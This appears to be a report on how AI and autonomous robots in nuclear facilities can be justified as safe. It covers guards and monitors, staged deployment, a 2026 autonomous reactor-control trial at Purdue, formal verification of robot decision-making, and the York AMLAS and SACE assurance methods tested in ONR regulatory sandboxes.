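A series of individually harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. Suppose a robot in a glovebox moves canisters of plutonium to a shelf where four are known to be safe together. A guard that checks only the weight and speed of each move will let the robot deliver a fifth. A guard that counts canisters will stop it and is still a simple device, but somebody has to think of the problem before building it. Nobody can list every sequence beforehand, and Adelard points out that without a way to check a plan before it starts, a monitor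 can only react when the system reaches an unsafe state. This may be early enough for a slow build-up of canisters but too late for a stack about to topple.

Where there is time, engineers can check the whole plan before anything moves. Adelard suggests testing it on a digital twin, a computer model that is kept up to date with the real equipment. The AI then only has to propose plans, and conventional software rejects the bad ones. This can justify using an AI component that produces 999 useless designs and one excellent one, if ordinary engineering analysis can reliably pick out the excellent one. A digital twin works less well for a heap of tangled waste, because the model would have to include which cans have rusted through.

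Guards are also poor at catching output that is plausible but wrong. If the robot puts an intermediate level can into the low level box, the force, speed and route may all be within limits. Adelard notes that such failures may go unnoticed until they start to affect other equipment. A guard that checks only the robot's commands would miss the error, but the radiation check on each full box might catch it, if it is sensitive enough to detect one misplaced item among many correct ones. If an AI component wrongly predicts when a pump will need maintenance, nothing may reveal the error until the pump breaks.

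A guard can be so strict that the AI is no longer worth having. Suppose a rusty can ruptures at a grip of 80 newtons, and the robot needs 120 newtons to lift the heaviest pipes. A fixed limit of 70 newtons protects the cans but leaves those pipes for people to handle, so they again receive some of the radiation dose that the robot was meant to spare them. A guard with separate limits for cans and pipes would solve this, but it would have to tell them apart, which is part of the job that required a neural network in the first place.

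False alarms are another drawback. If the guard wrongly blocked 1% of 60,000 moves a year, it would stop the robot 600 times, or about once every three hours and 20 minutes of work. Adelard warns that an AI system with frequent failures or false alarms can put extra strain on operators and other equipment, which increases risk even if the system has no safety function of its own. Staff who restart the robot several times a day may also check less carefully why it stopped.

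### Adelard's four stages of deployment

Adelard proposes introducing AI into British nuclear plants in stages, starting where safeguards can do most of the work.

| Stage | Examples | What the safety case mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting maintenance, drawing attention to important alarms, a chat assistant for operators or designers | Showing that the AI does not interfere with safety functions |
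| Some safety risk, which the wider system can limit | AI with limited control inside hard limits, an AI trip function with a conventional system or an operator as backup | Guards and monitors that catch most failures |
| Some safety risk, which is hard to limit | A fully autonomous system that has a safe state, with simpler AI or fixed rules checking its decisions | Low consequences, and the ability to recover |
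| Safety-critical, with tight constraints | AI whose failure would significantly affect safety functions | Showing that the benefits justify the risk and that the risk is ALARP |

In the second stage, the safety claim rests mostly on conventional safeguards. In the third, ordinary equipment may not be able to assess the AI's behaviour, so Adelard suggests that a simpler, more understandable model, such as a decision tree, could veto the AI's decisions. The dutyholder would then have to justify that second model, which might itself have learned from data. The second model would be simpler than the AI component it checks, but it would not be a conventional safeguard like a force limiter.

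In the fourth stage, the AI component's reliability becomes important again. Adelard expects restrictions on how companies design and use such systems, which might include a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision. It also thinks that, for some uses, restrictions strict enough to make the risk acceptable may remove any advantage over conventional equipment.

Adelard recommends researching all four stages at the same time, but deploying the simpler and less critical systems first so that the industry can learn from them. It treats the boundaries between stages as approximate, because some AI is much easier to understand and test than other AI. In March 2026 Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first phase of its research plan, which should last one to two years. During a second phase of one to five years, it expects regulators to accept the first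 AI components in uses that need only modest reliability. More critical uses, such as AI in control rooms, belong to a third phase of three to ten years.

Adelard leaves to future research the question of how much risk reduction a dutyholder can claim for a guard around an AI component. The figure of one failure in 1,000 demands is reasonable for an illustration, but no nuclear regulator has agreed to it for such a guard.

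### The reactor-control trials of 2026

Researchers have tried a similar arrangement on a working reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a trial, announced on 13 July, with Purdue University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Working from Idaho Falls, the team adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small reactor on Purdue's campus in Indiana. The control system linked the reactor to the laboratory's computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud data centre in Virginia.

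The remote system moved one auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand. The controller was a conventional automatic loop in the first part of the trial. The team then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The reactor's own safety systems stayed in place throughout. Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's scientific computing and AI division, said that these systems "always have the final say in this experiment".

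*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental rig in Purdue's reactor pool with its own control system, separate from the one that operates the reactor's three normal control rods. The rig has its own rod, probably the one used in the trial. This rod is a sealed plastic container of indium foils on an aluminium extension. A motorised actuator moves it, displacing some of the surrounding water and slightly changing the rate of the chain reaction.

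Data leaves the reactor's control system through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. The digital twin receives measurements from the reactor but can send commands only to the test rig. A faulty or compromised AI controller could therefore move the auxiliary rod badly, but it could not reach the normal control rods or the protection system through this link. Theos and colleagues also measured how strongly the auxiliary rod affects the reactor at each position. A dutyholder would need this sort of evidence to show that the worst possible movement is tolerable.

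The trial is good evidence that engineers can connect a learned controller to a real reactor without giving it authority over the safety systems. It is much weaker evidence of the controller's reliability, and the laboratory's announcement gives no error rate. PUR-1 is also unusually tolerant of errors. Its total output would run about ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), and water cools the core by natural circulation, without pumps. In a large power reactor, a poor decision about power could affect heat removal in ways that PUR-1 cannot reproduce.

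The trial also seems to appear in Microsoft's *Powering America’s Genesis Mission* (2026), which announced a $60 million commitment to an American government programme for using AI in science. Microsoft credits Idaho National Laboratory with showing that cloud computing can enable autonomous remote operation of "nuclear power generators", although PUR-1 is a research reactor that does not supply power. The other nuclear work in the announcement is about preparing licensing and safety documents faster, not controlling reactors.

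Nuclear Engineering International reports that Prometheus, a related project of the US national laboratories, has shown that AI could control a simulated small reactor. The simulation put no physical protection at risk. Idaho National Laboratory says the project aims to use AI in operating real reactors, with people still involved.

### Whether existing regulation is enough

If conventional equipment carries the safety claim, regulators may need few new rules for AI, because they already know how to assess such equipment. A US review in October 2024 concluded that the existing regulatory regime is sufficient. The British version of this argument, from April 2026, is that goal-setting law accommodates AI better than prescriptive rules do.

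CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give an example that partly supports both claims. A company wants to install an AI system in a control room to help operators make decisions. No standard covers this exact use, but standards exist for control rooms, safety software and classifying equipment by importance. The company would apply the parts that fit and use a gap analysis to find the features of the AI system that they do not cover. It would then manage the remaining risk, either with AI-based techniques that reveal how the system could fail or with conventional equipment that the standards fully cover. A company could follow this procedure in any of the three countries without waiting for a new law.

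But the same paper calls existing standards only a starting point, because they were not written with AI in mind. The regulators said that standards for designing and justifying nuclear AI did not yet provide enough assurance where the consequences of failure are high, and they did not expect agreed nuclear AI standards soon. In 2026 Adelard still found AI standards too immature to be a solid foundation for judging a system. It recommended that ONR update its safety assessment principles and guidance, and consider replacing the two-part justification for software with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence.

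Whether existing regulation is enough therefore depends on what it has to do. Regulators already have the legal power to assess and refuse an AI system, and they have good methods for assessing a force limiter or a data diode. But they have no agreed way to estimate how often an AI component will give dangerous commands, and the guard calculation depends on that number.

The British claim is plausible, because under goal-setting law a company does not need the exemptions that prescriptive rules can require. But a British company with a waste robot would still need evidence for an upper limit on the rate of dangerous commands, and it would have less guidance on what ONR would accept than it has for a pump.

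The Purdue trial also counts against a strong version of the British claim. It took place at a reactor licensed by the NRC, whereas the British regulatory sandbox of 2023 produced example safety cases. Idaho National Laboratory says its approach fits NRC requirements because the new system operates alongside the reactor's safety controls and does not replace them. A more prescriptive regime can evidently accommodate AI that stays outside the safety systems, at least at a very small reactor. The trial did not test how either regime would treat AI inside those systems. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that each may still want to assess a use of AI that another has accepted.

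## The view that the decision-making itself can be verified

How much a guard has to do depends on how often the AI component gives a dangerous command. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Luckcuck and other researchers who have worked on nuclear robotics at the universities of Manchester and Liverpool think engineers can sometimes prove that the component will never give one. In their view, engineers don't have to list a robot's choices in advance if they can prove that the rules producing those choices keep them within stated limits.

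Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) argued in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that the most important thing to check is that the program in charge never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Such a program often replaces a human operator, and both can act only on the information they have. The approach requires a different design of robot, with rules that engineers can read and analyse.

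### Beliefs, goals and plans

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design in which neural networks do only narrow jobs, such as recognising objects in a camera image. An ordinary program, known as a belief-desire-intention agent, makes the larger decisions. A belief is a possibly false statement in the program's memory, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal that the program is pursuing now. Engineers write the program's plans beforehand and specify the conditions under which each applies.

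The robot repeats a short cycle:

1. Sensors take measurements, and perception software turns them into statements.
2. The agent stores the statements as beliefs.
3. It looks for a plan whose conditions match its beliefs and goals.
4. It sends the plan's next action to conventional control software, which drives the motors.

In the waste robot, a neural network might still recognise a rusty can, but a written plan would limit the grip to 70 newtons on anything the agent believes is a rusty can. If the robot crushed a can, an investigator could find out whether the plan or the belief was wrong. An inspector could also ask why the robot cannot go to a certain point. The agent would try out the instruction without moving and report, for example, that the point is too close to a storage drum.

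The drawback is that somebody has to write the plans. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call the choice between explicit reasoning and learned behaviour a compromise, because explicit reasoning is often easier to follow and verify, while learned behaviour typically scales better. Pulling tangled waste apart may need more plans than anyone can write. Written plans suit an inspection robot better, because its main decisions are where to go next and when to turn back.

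### Checking every state of a small robot

The usual method of proof is model checking, in which a computer checks whether a stated property holds in every state a system can reach. Suppose a rover inspects a room in a waste store. It has three beliefs: whether it is inside the room, whether the door is open, and whether the dose rate in the room is above a limit. It must never drive in while it believes the dose rate is above the limit.

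| Believed position | Believed state of door | Believed dose rate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Closed | Above limit | Wait |
| Outside | Closed | Below limit | Open the door |
| Outside | Open | Above limit | Close the door |
| Outside | Open | Below limit | Drive in |
| Inside | Open | Above limit | Drive out |
| Inside | Open | Below limit | Take a reading |

The checker starts with the rover outside and the door closed. It has no model of the radiation, so after every action it tries both possible beliefs about the dose rate. Opening the door leads to two new states, and driving in leads to two more. Every action from these six states leads back to one of the six, so the search is complete. (Three yes-or-no beliefs have eight combinations, but the rover is never inside with the door closed, which rules out two.) "Drive in" appears in only one row, where the believed dose rate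 is below the limit, so the rule holds however the radiation changes and however long the rover runs.

Suppose the engineer had assumed that one dose check before opening the door was enough, and had written the plan for an open door as "drive in". The checker would report the sequence that breaks the rule: the first reading is low, the rover opens the door, the new reading is high, and the rover drives in anyway. A tester who set the dose rate only once, at the start of each trial, would never see this failure.

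Dennis and colleagues replace the property that nothing bad ever happens (□ ¬bad) with the property that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening (□ B ¬bad). Proving the first property requires a model of the world, while the second is about the agent's memory, which has a limited number of states.

That number can still be very large. Twenty yes-or-no beliefs have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reports that this growth is a problem for systems with many agents and goals, though its automated checks worked on the decision-making of a logistics system with three real mobile robots.

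Some verification tools check the program itself rather than a simplified model of it. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022) used one on the agent that controls a simulated rover in a nuclear waste store. The rover visits 12 points and measures the radiation at each. The check confirmed that whenever the agent believes the radiation is medium or high, it eventually sets off for the exit.

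### The 2023 case for a robot in a storage pond

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, tried to fit this kind of proof into a British nuclear safety case, with comments from ONR and Sellafield Ltd. Their hypothetical robot floats on a spent-fuel pond more than 10 metres deep and surveys it to help with the clean-up. It uses both learned components and explicit rules.

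The top claim is that the robot is adequately safe for its task. It is supported by claims that the company compared the options and justified its choice, identified the hazards, derived safety requirements from them, met those requirements, followed standards and good practice, and will use the robot within a safety management system. The detailed argument covers one hazard, a collision with the pond's structure or contents. Anderson and Dennis put the consequence at a dose of less than 2 millisieverts, so the robot does not need to be as reliable as a reactor protection system.

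Anderson and Dennis offer two ways to deal with a collision. The first is a guard of whiskers around the robot that press small switches, which cut the power to the propellers. The guard is crude, but its simplicity makes a reliability claim easy to support, and they are reasonably certain that a company could use it now.

In the second, the robot steers away from the obstacle or reverses. Either a neural network that classifies camera images or a separate collision sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, can trigger this on its own, so the robot still reacts if the network misses an obstacle that the sensor detects. A program of explicit rules then chooses the evasive move. The evidence would include model checking of those rules, an analysis of how the hardware can fail, and both parts of the usual justification for software. The case makes no safety claim for the image classifier, because Anderson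 and Dennis think nobody can yet support one.

They admit several gaps:

- The robot does not exist, so parts of the case are placeholders for missing documents.
- The checking tool is academic software and relies on the Java programming language, where a safety-critical language and operating system would be preferable.
- They know of no checker that works directly on program code and can also prove that the robot reacts in time. They suggest a separate timer that stops the robot if it reacts too slowly.

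They conclude that the second method is feasible in the medium term, and that it has a methodology but still lacks suitable languages and tools. This is fair for the rules, but the case avoids the hardest problem by leaving the classifier out of the claim. The case works because an ultrasonic sensor can detect a wall, whereas no equally simple sensor can tell a rusty can from a sound one.

### What has followed

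Two projects from November 2025 went further. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a verified agent on a real four-wheeled robot of a kind suited to nuclear inspection. Conventional navigation software drives the robot, and the agent's only plan is to stop it if a laser scanner detects anything within 5 centimetres.

The checker proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. This is weaker than the requirement, which was to stop immediately. The tool cannot handle explicit times, so a robot that stopped an hour later would also pass. The plan also records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the stop command, whether or not the wheels have stopped. A second proof, on a model of the program that passes commands to the wheels, showed that a stop request replaces every speed command with zero.

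Laboratory tests filled part of the gap. The team moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. But the agent shared its scanner and computer with the navigation software it was supposed to supervise. ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a presentation to a nuclear robotics workshop, had warned that separating control from protection might be difficult in a robot. Benjumea and colleagues say their design allows separate hardware, and a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job, but they want the agent to do things a cut-off cannot, such as guiding the robot back to a door. Verified reasoning would be most useful for such tasks, because stopping is not always safe.

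The other project has a larger set of rules but no physical trial. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models an inspection robot with two radiation thresholds. A safety program slows the robot above the first threshold and stops it above the second until someone retrieves it. The program ignores the operator's commands in both conditions. The checker explored all 209 states of the program and confirmed that it never gets stuck and that the events it receives fully determine its behaviour. Another tool calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its route, and a plug-in rewrites part of the safety argument when those results change.

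The project team includes an engineer from Amentum, a nuclear contractor, and compares its method with the principles in the 2024 paper by the British, American and Canadian regulators. This comparison does not imply that the regulators endorse the method. The team left learned components to future work. Farrell and colleagues still list acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

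### When the beliefs are wrong

The main objection is that a proof about beliefs does not show that the beliefs are true. If the invented rover's dose meter reads too low, the rover will drive into a dangerous room while still obeying its rule. Dennis and colleagues accept this, writing that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

Their reply is that the proof confines the hard part of the problem to perception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rover reaches the door of a dangerous room 50 times a year, and that its meter wrongly reads low on one occasion in 1,000. It will then enter a dangerous room about

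50 per year × 0.001 = 0.05 times a year,

or once in 20 years. The calculation needs no estimate of how often the rover would choose to enter a room it knew to be dangerous, because the proof has reduced that to zero. Without the proof, analysts would need a figure for the rover's choices as well.

The reply is convincing for a dose meter, because engineers have calibration records and failure rates for such instruments, but it is much weaker when the belief comes from a neural network. If the waste robot mistakes a rusty can for a pipe, the plan for pipes allows 120 newtons, and the can ruptures. Farrell and colleagues note that existing specification languages do not capture what it means for a vision system to be correct. The dutyholder can use the proof to identify which perception errors matter, but needs other evidence of how often they happen.

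Errors can also arise outside perception, such as when a message arrives late or a brake slips. Luckcuck and colleagues tested whether their rover was where its navigation software reported. In 47 simulated runs, it finished on average 21.4 centimetres from its goal, which they judged acceptable because they had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres in each direction. But the worst run ended 43 centimetres away. If a rule requires the rover to stay half a metre from any drum, the safety case needs a margin for that error, even though the agent's decisions are proved correct.

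### Proofs about learned controllers

Some learned systems, such as a neural network that sets a motor's speed directly from sensor readings, have no explicit rules to check. Mathematicians and control engineers can still prove properties of such a network if they have equations for the machine it controls. Common properties are that the machine stays within safe limits for a given time from any starting state in a given range, that it settles at its target, or that it never crosses a stated boundary. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one of the available verification tools for control problems.

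Reachability analysis, the method for the first property, follows a whole range of states at once. In a made-up example, a robot approaches a wall, and a "network" of a single neuron sets its speed once a second. If d is the distance to the wall in metres, the speed in metres per second is 0.5d − 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The robot starts between 1.0 and 1.2 metres away and must stay at least 0.3 metres from the wall.

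At the start, the speed is between 0.3 and 0.4 metres per second. The simplest method combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, and the longest distance with the lowest speed. By this calculation, the robot is between 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 metres from the wall after one second. The method then repeats the calculation from that range.

| Time | True range of distances (m) | Calculated range (m) |
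|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 to 1.20 | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| 1 second | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| 2 seconds | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.80 |
| 3 seconds | 0.475 to 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.80 |

The real robot slows down as it approaches and never gets closer than 0.4 metres. The calculated range falls below the limit after three seconds, so the proof fails even though the robot is safe. If the equations are right, the method never declares an unsafe robot safe, but it can fail to recognise a safe one. Better tools account for the link between high speeds and long distances, which would remove the error in this example.

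With large networks, the calculated ranges still become too wide to be useful. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that this kind of analysis is limited to small controllers with hundreds of neurons, and that directly verifying motion planners with millions is intractable. In its solution, the large network proposes a path and a small, verified controller keeps the robot close to it. As in the belief-desire-intention design, engineers only need to verify a small part of the system.

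Farrell and colleagues describe another approach, a "shield" that restricts a learning system's actions during training and in use so that it provably satisfies stated safety rules. They say that building correct and useful models of the surroundings is still difficult. The equations have a similar weakness to the rover's beliefs, because a proof about a simulated machine applies to the real one only if the differences between them stay within the range the proof allows for. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which the controller has only an uncertain estimate of the machine's state.

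None of this work is about controlling a reactor. A proof might be possible for a controller like the one in the Purdue trial, because moving one rod may need only a small network and physicists have good equations for the power of a small reactor. A network that managed a whole power station would be far harder to verify, because it would be larger and somebody would have to justify a model of the station.

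### Proving the right property

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of hard theorems. This may make it much easier to prove that a program meets its specification, and may make such proofs feasible for larger programs. Engineers still have to write the specification, and they can easily write one that does not match what they want.

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a rule that warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's slower mode, but one of their formulas requires only that the robot will, at some point, be in that mode at warning-level radiation. A robot that entered the slower mode at one warning but not at the next would satisfy the formula. A separate check on the robot's speed commands comes closer to the rule they describe.

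Luckcuck and colleagues found a similar mistake in their own work. They wanted to prove that the rover inspects every point it reaches, and wrote the property as "if the rover has arrived at this point, it eventually carries out an inspection". But the inspection command did not name the point, so a rover that reached point 4 without inspecting it would still satisfy the property once it inspected point 5. They added a version that uses the agent's record of which points it has inspected. This version fits their intention better, but it is again a statement about what the agent believes.

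## The view that the case should argue from training data and operating conditions

Proving that a robot's decision rules are correct does little good if the robot mistakes a rusty can for a pipe. Whether it makes that mistake depends on the examples its neural network learned from and on how closely the cell resembles them. Safety engineers at the University of York think a safety case can address both directly. The dutyholder would argue that the training data suited the task, that the trained network meets measurable requirements, and that the robot stays safe both in a described set of conditions and when it leaves them.

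McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues write in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", but that engineers have to supplement them. York has produced two methods for this. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component, and SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system. Each consists of a series of engineering activities and a set of template arguments that the dutyholder fills in with its own requirements and evidence.

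### AMLAS, for a learned component

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages. For the network that recognises rusty cans in the waste robot, they would go roughly like this:

1. Scoping. Engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole robot and decide how much the network has to contribute to each. If a force limiter already protects the cans, the network has less to do.
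2. Requirements. They turn the network's share into figures that somebody can measure, such as the proportion of rusty cans it must recognise.
3. Data. They specify what the examples must contain, then collect them, check them and divide them into three sets.
4. Training. Developers train the network on the first set and use the second to test it as they go.
5. Verification. Testers check the trained network against the requirements, using the third set.
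6. Deployment. Engineers install the network on the robot's own computer and test the two together, because a correct answer that arrives too late may be useless.

A bad result at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence in total.

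The missing specification causes trouble again at the second stage. One of York's examples is a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. The engineers replace this with requirements on the network's output. The network must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place them within 5 pixels of their true position, in any pose and in all the lighting the car will meet. A tester can check these figures, but meeting them does not show that the car is safe. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what the requirements state a "semantic gap". They think it is very hard to write even a credible set of requirements for an open environment, let alone a complete one.

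AMLAS therefore does not supply the missing specification. Experts review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely. The argument also depends on the requirements for the whole system being correct, which the dutyholder has to justify elsewhere in the safety case.

### What makes training data adequate

The most distinctive part of AMLAS is its argument about data. The dutyholder writes and justifies requirements for four properties of the data before anyone trains the network.

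| Property | What the dutyholder has to show | Example for the waste robot |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The examples match the conditions of use | Pictures come from cameras placed as they are in the cell |
| Completeness | The examples cover the stated range of conditions | Cans appear at every degree of rust and every permitted light level |
| Accuracy | The labels are right | Somebody has inspected the cans labelled as sound |
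| Balance | No important group is too scarce | There are enough badly rusted cans, from every building |

The accuracy of labels can matter a great deal. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three eye specialists labelled the training images. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with a verdict the three reached together, the same model made 30% fewer errors. To show why balance in the data matters, they cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, although doctors would use it for women too.

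A check for balance could also reveal that the yellow lids in the earlier example appeared only on intermediate level cans, but only if somebody had thought to record lid colour. A check for completeness has the same weakness, because the dutyholder can measure completeness only against the kinds of variation it has listed.

Longer lists of conditions also quickly increase the number of pictures needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers consider five light levels, six types of can, four degrees of rust and eight orientations. There are 960 combinations, which require 9,600 pictures at ten for each. Adding five lid colours raises the total to 48,000. The pictures have to show real cans, or copies close enough that using them can be justified, and some combinations may hardly exist.

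Even so, this approach is better than a test score alone, because a reviewer who can see that the data contain no cans from a certain building can object before the robot encounters one.

### SACE, for the whole system

AMLAS covers only the learned component. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) begin with where the system will operate and what it will do there without human help.

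In the first of eight stages, engineers write an operational domain model, which describes the conditions under which they can show that the system is safe. The level of detail is hard to get right. A model for an office robot that lists only "walls" leaves out the translucent ones that some sensors cannot detect, but a model with too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. The engineers also describe the scenarios that the system will meet in these conditions.

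The second stage is a search for hazardous decisions. At each point where the system has to choose, analysts list the possible states of the world, what the system might believe about them, and the options open to it. Then they work out what would happen in each case. For the waste robot's choice of grip, using the forces from earlier examples, the analysis might begin like this:

| Actual item | What the robot takes it for | Grip at 70 newtons | Grip at 120 newtons |
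|---|---|---|---|
| Rusty can | Rusty can | Safe | Can ruptures |
| Rusty can | Heavy pipe | Safe | Can ruptures |
| Heavy pipe | Heavy pipe | Pipe may slip | Safe |
| Heavy pipe | Rusty can | Pipe may slip | Safe |

The robot's belief does not change the outcome, but it tells engineers whether to improve the robot's perception or its decisions.

The third stage produces the safe operating concept, which sets out how the system must behave to deal with every hazardous scenario found. It can limit the system to a narrower range of operating conditions when something breaks. For example, a driverless shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed to a place where passengers can get off.

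In the next three stages, engineers pass the requirements down to individual components, justify the design, and look for hazards that the design has introduced. They use AMLAS here for any component that uses machine learning. The seventh stage deals with operation outside the described conditions. In the eighth, engineers verify the system, often with simulations. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that SACE encourages them to cover a wide range of scenarios but gives little guidance on how.

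The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so a British dutyholder would have to use the ALARP test.

### The robotic glovebox

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) presents the most detailed nuclear trial of SACE, a safety case for a robot that prepares radioactive samples. The team wrote it for the Robotics and AI Collaboration (RAICo), a programme involving the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and offered it as input to ONR's first regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed technology together, outside the formal permission process.

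The autonomous system is hypothetical, but it is based on real equipment, a modified glovebox with two robot arms, meant for samples of low radioactivity. Cameras on the glovebox and on the end of an arm would locate a sample, and the AI would then decide how to identify, cut, clean and package it. The team already used image recognition software to pick up and place objects in research.

The glovebox could do too many things for the team to analyse them all, so the team kept four tasks: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample, and classifying an object. Posting items from the glovebox is hazardous, but the team left it out because they did not think a robot could yet do it by itself.

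Two of the hazardous scenarios show how the argument works.

| Hazardous scenario | Possible harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is carrying an object, its mounting frame is in the way, and it keeps going | The frame is damaged and the glovebox leaks | The arm keeps a safe distance from the frame while moving |
| The arm is grasping a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, and it continues | The object breaks, or contamination spreads inside the glovebox | The arm has the right tool attached before it grasps |

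In the finished case, a claim that the glovebox is safe in its described conditions would rest on a claim that the requirements deal with every hazardous scenario. Evidence that the design meets each requirement would sit beneath that second claim. Keeping the arm away from the frame might depend partly on the cameras, so some of the evidence would come from AMLAS.

Most of this evidence did not exist in 2024. The team had finished the first two stages and written some requirements for the third, and it estimated that the project was about 40% complete. It had not yet set a figure for "a safe distance". It had no test results to show that the AI would keep to that distance, and it had not analysed what would happen outside the described conditions. The team had also found no systematic way to show that its analysis of decisions was complete, so it relied on peer review.

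Mulvana and colleagues thought the method worthwhile because traditional analysis does not fully examine the decisions an autonomous system can make. Two of them also helped write SACE, so their approval is not independent, but their criticisms are more persuasive. They expected the method to roughly double the effort spent on safety assurance in the short term. They also concluded that engineers cannot apply SACE after choosing the hardware, but found that few nuclear projects start without hardware constraints. In many cases they realised that ordinary automation could easily replace the autonomous decision, which would let the dutyholder avoid the hardest part of the safety case.

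RAICo does not appear to have published a finished version, but it has continued to fund work in the same area. According to the University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025), a RAICo-funded project called AID began in 2024, and in January 2025 York demonstrated its safety work on a robotic arm to regulators and industry.

### The sandbox trials of 2025–26

The first sandbox, in 2023, covered two uses of AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) repeats some of its lessons, including that new training data can greatly affect performance, and that a system combining several streams of data is less sensitive to small changes in any one of them. The report is mainly about a second sandbox, which ran for seven months and ended in March. In it, ONR and other regulators discussed three systems with Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield Ltd, Nuclear Restoration Services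 (which is decommissioning older sites) and the company building Hinkley Point C.

| System | What the AI does | Accuracy | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Finds defects in radiographs (images like medical X-rays) and decides which need action | Target: 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the films with actionable defects and a sample of the rest |
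| Sludge measurement | Estimates the stiffness of waste sludge from video of falling drops | Target: at least two drops right in every set of three | Qualified staff decide how full to make the waste skip |
| Waste sorting | Picks out particular items by sight | About 80% detection so far | A gamma detector without AI checks the items picked out |

The participants worked with a mock safety case built on the claims that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system initially meets them, and that it will continue to meet them. York took part, and AMLAS served as an example of how another industry had approached the problem.

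The weld target is the current industry standard, and it is far less demanding than the claims ONR accepts for protection software. A system that meets it may still miss one actionable defect in ten. By the formula for failure-free tests, engineers could support it with

ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4,

or 29 defects, if the system found every one. If it missed one, they would need 46. Separate claims for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion, three common defects, would need 29 examples of each.

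Even these numbers may be hard to reach, because manufacturers make good welds and so defects are scarce. ONR suggests that developers consider whether data from other applications, or artificial data, would be appropriate. Developers would then have to show that these images are relevant in AMLAS's sense. A component trained on exaggerated artificial pores might miss the faint ones in a real weld.

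The weld data also include no images of normal welds. Because the developers train and test their models only on images of each type of defect, their tests can show how many defects the system finds but not how often it raises a false alarm on a sound weld. A program that labelled every film defective would score 100%. The system is meant to spare radiographers from examining sound welds, so the developers will need to test it on sound welds before they can show that it is useful.

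To meet the sludge target of at least two correct results in 95% of three-drop sets, the component would have to be right on about 87% of drops, assuming its errors were independent. If it were right on only two drops out of three, 20 sets in 27 (about 74%) would contain at least two correct results. The errors may well not be independent, because a sludge unlike anything in the training data could mislead the system on all three drops. The developers had not yet created the training data. They expected to film materials of known stiffness falling from a test rig, so they would have to argue that these materials behave like real sludge.

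Judging the 80% figure for waste sorting requires knowing what happens to the other 20%. The gamma detector checks the items the AI picks out. If the AI picks low level items out of intermediate level waste, the ones it misses stay in the more expensive category and mostly waste money. If it picks out the more radioactive items, the ones it misses could end up with the low level waste unless something else catches them. The manual process has sent no items to the wrong place, and the companies want to match that record while working faster. The safety claim therefore depends mainly on the radiation check and on where unrecognised items go by default.

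### What the finding covers

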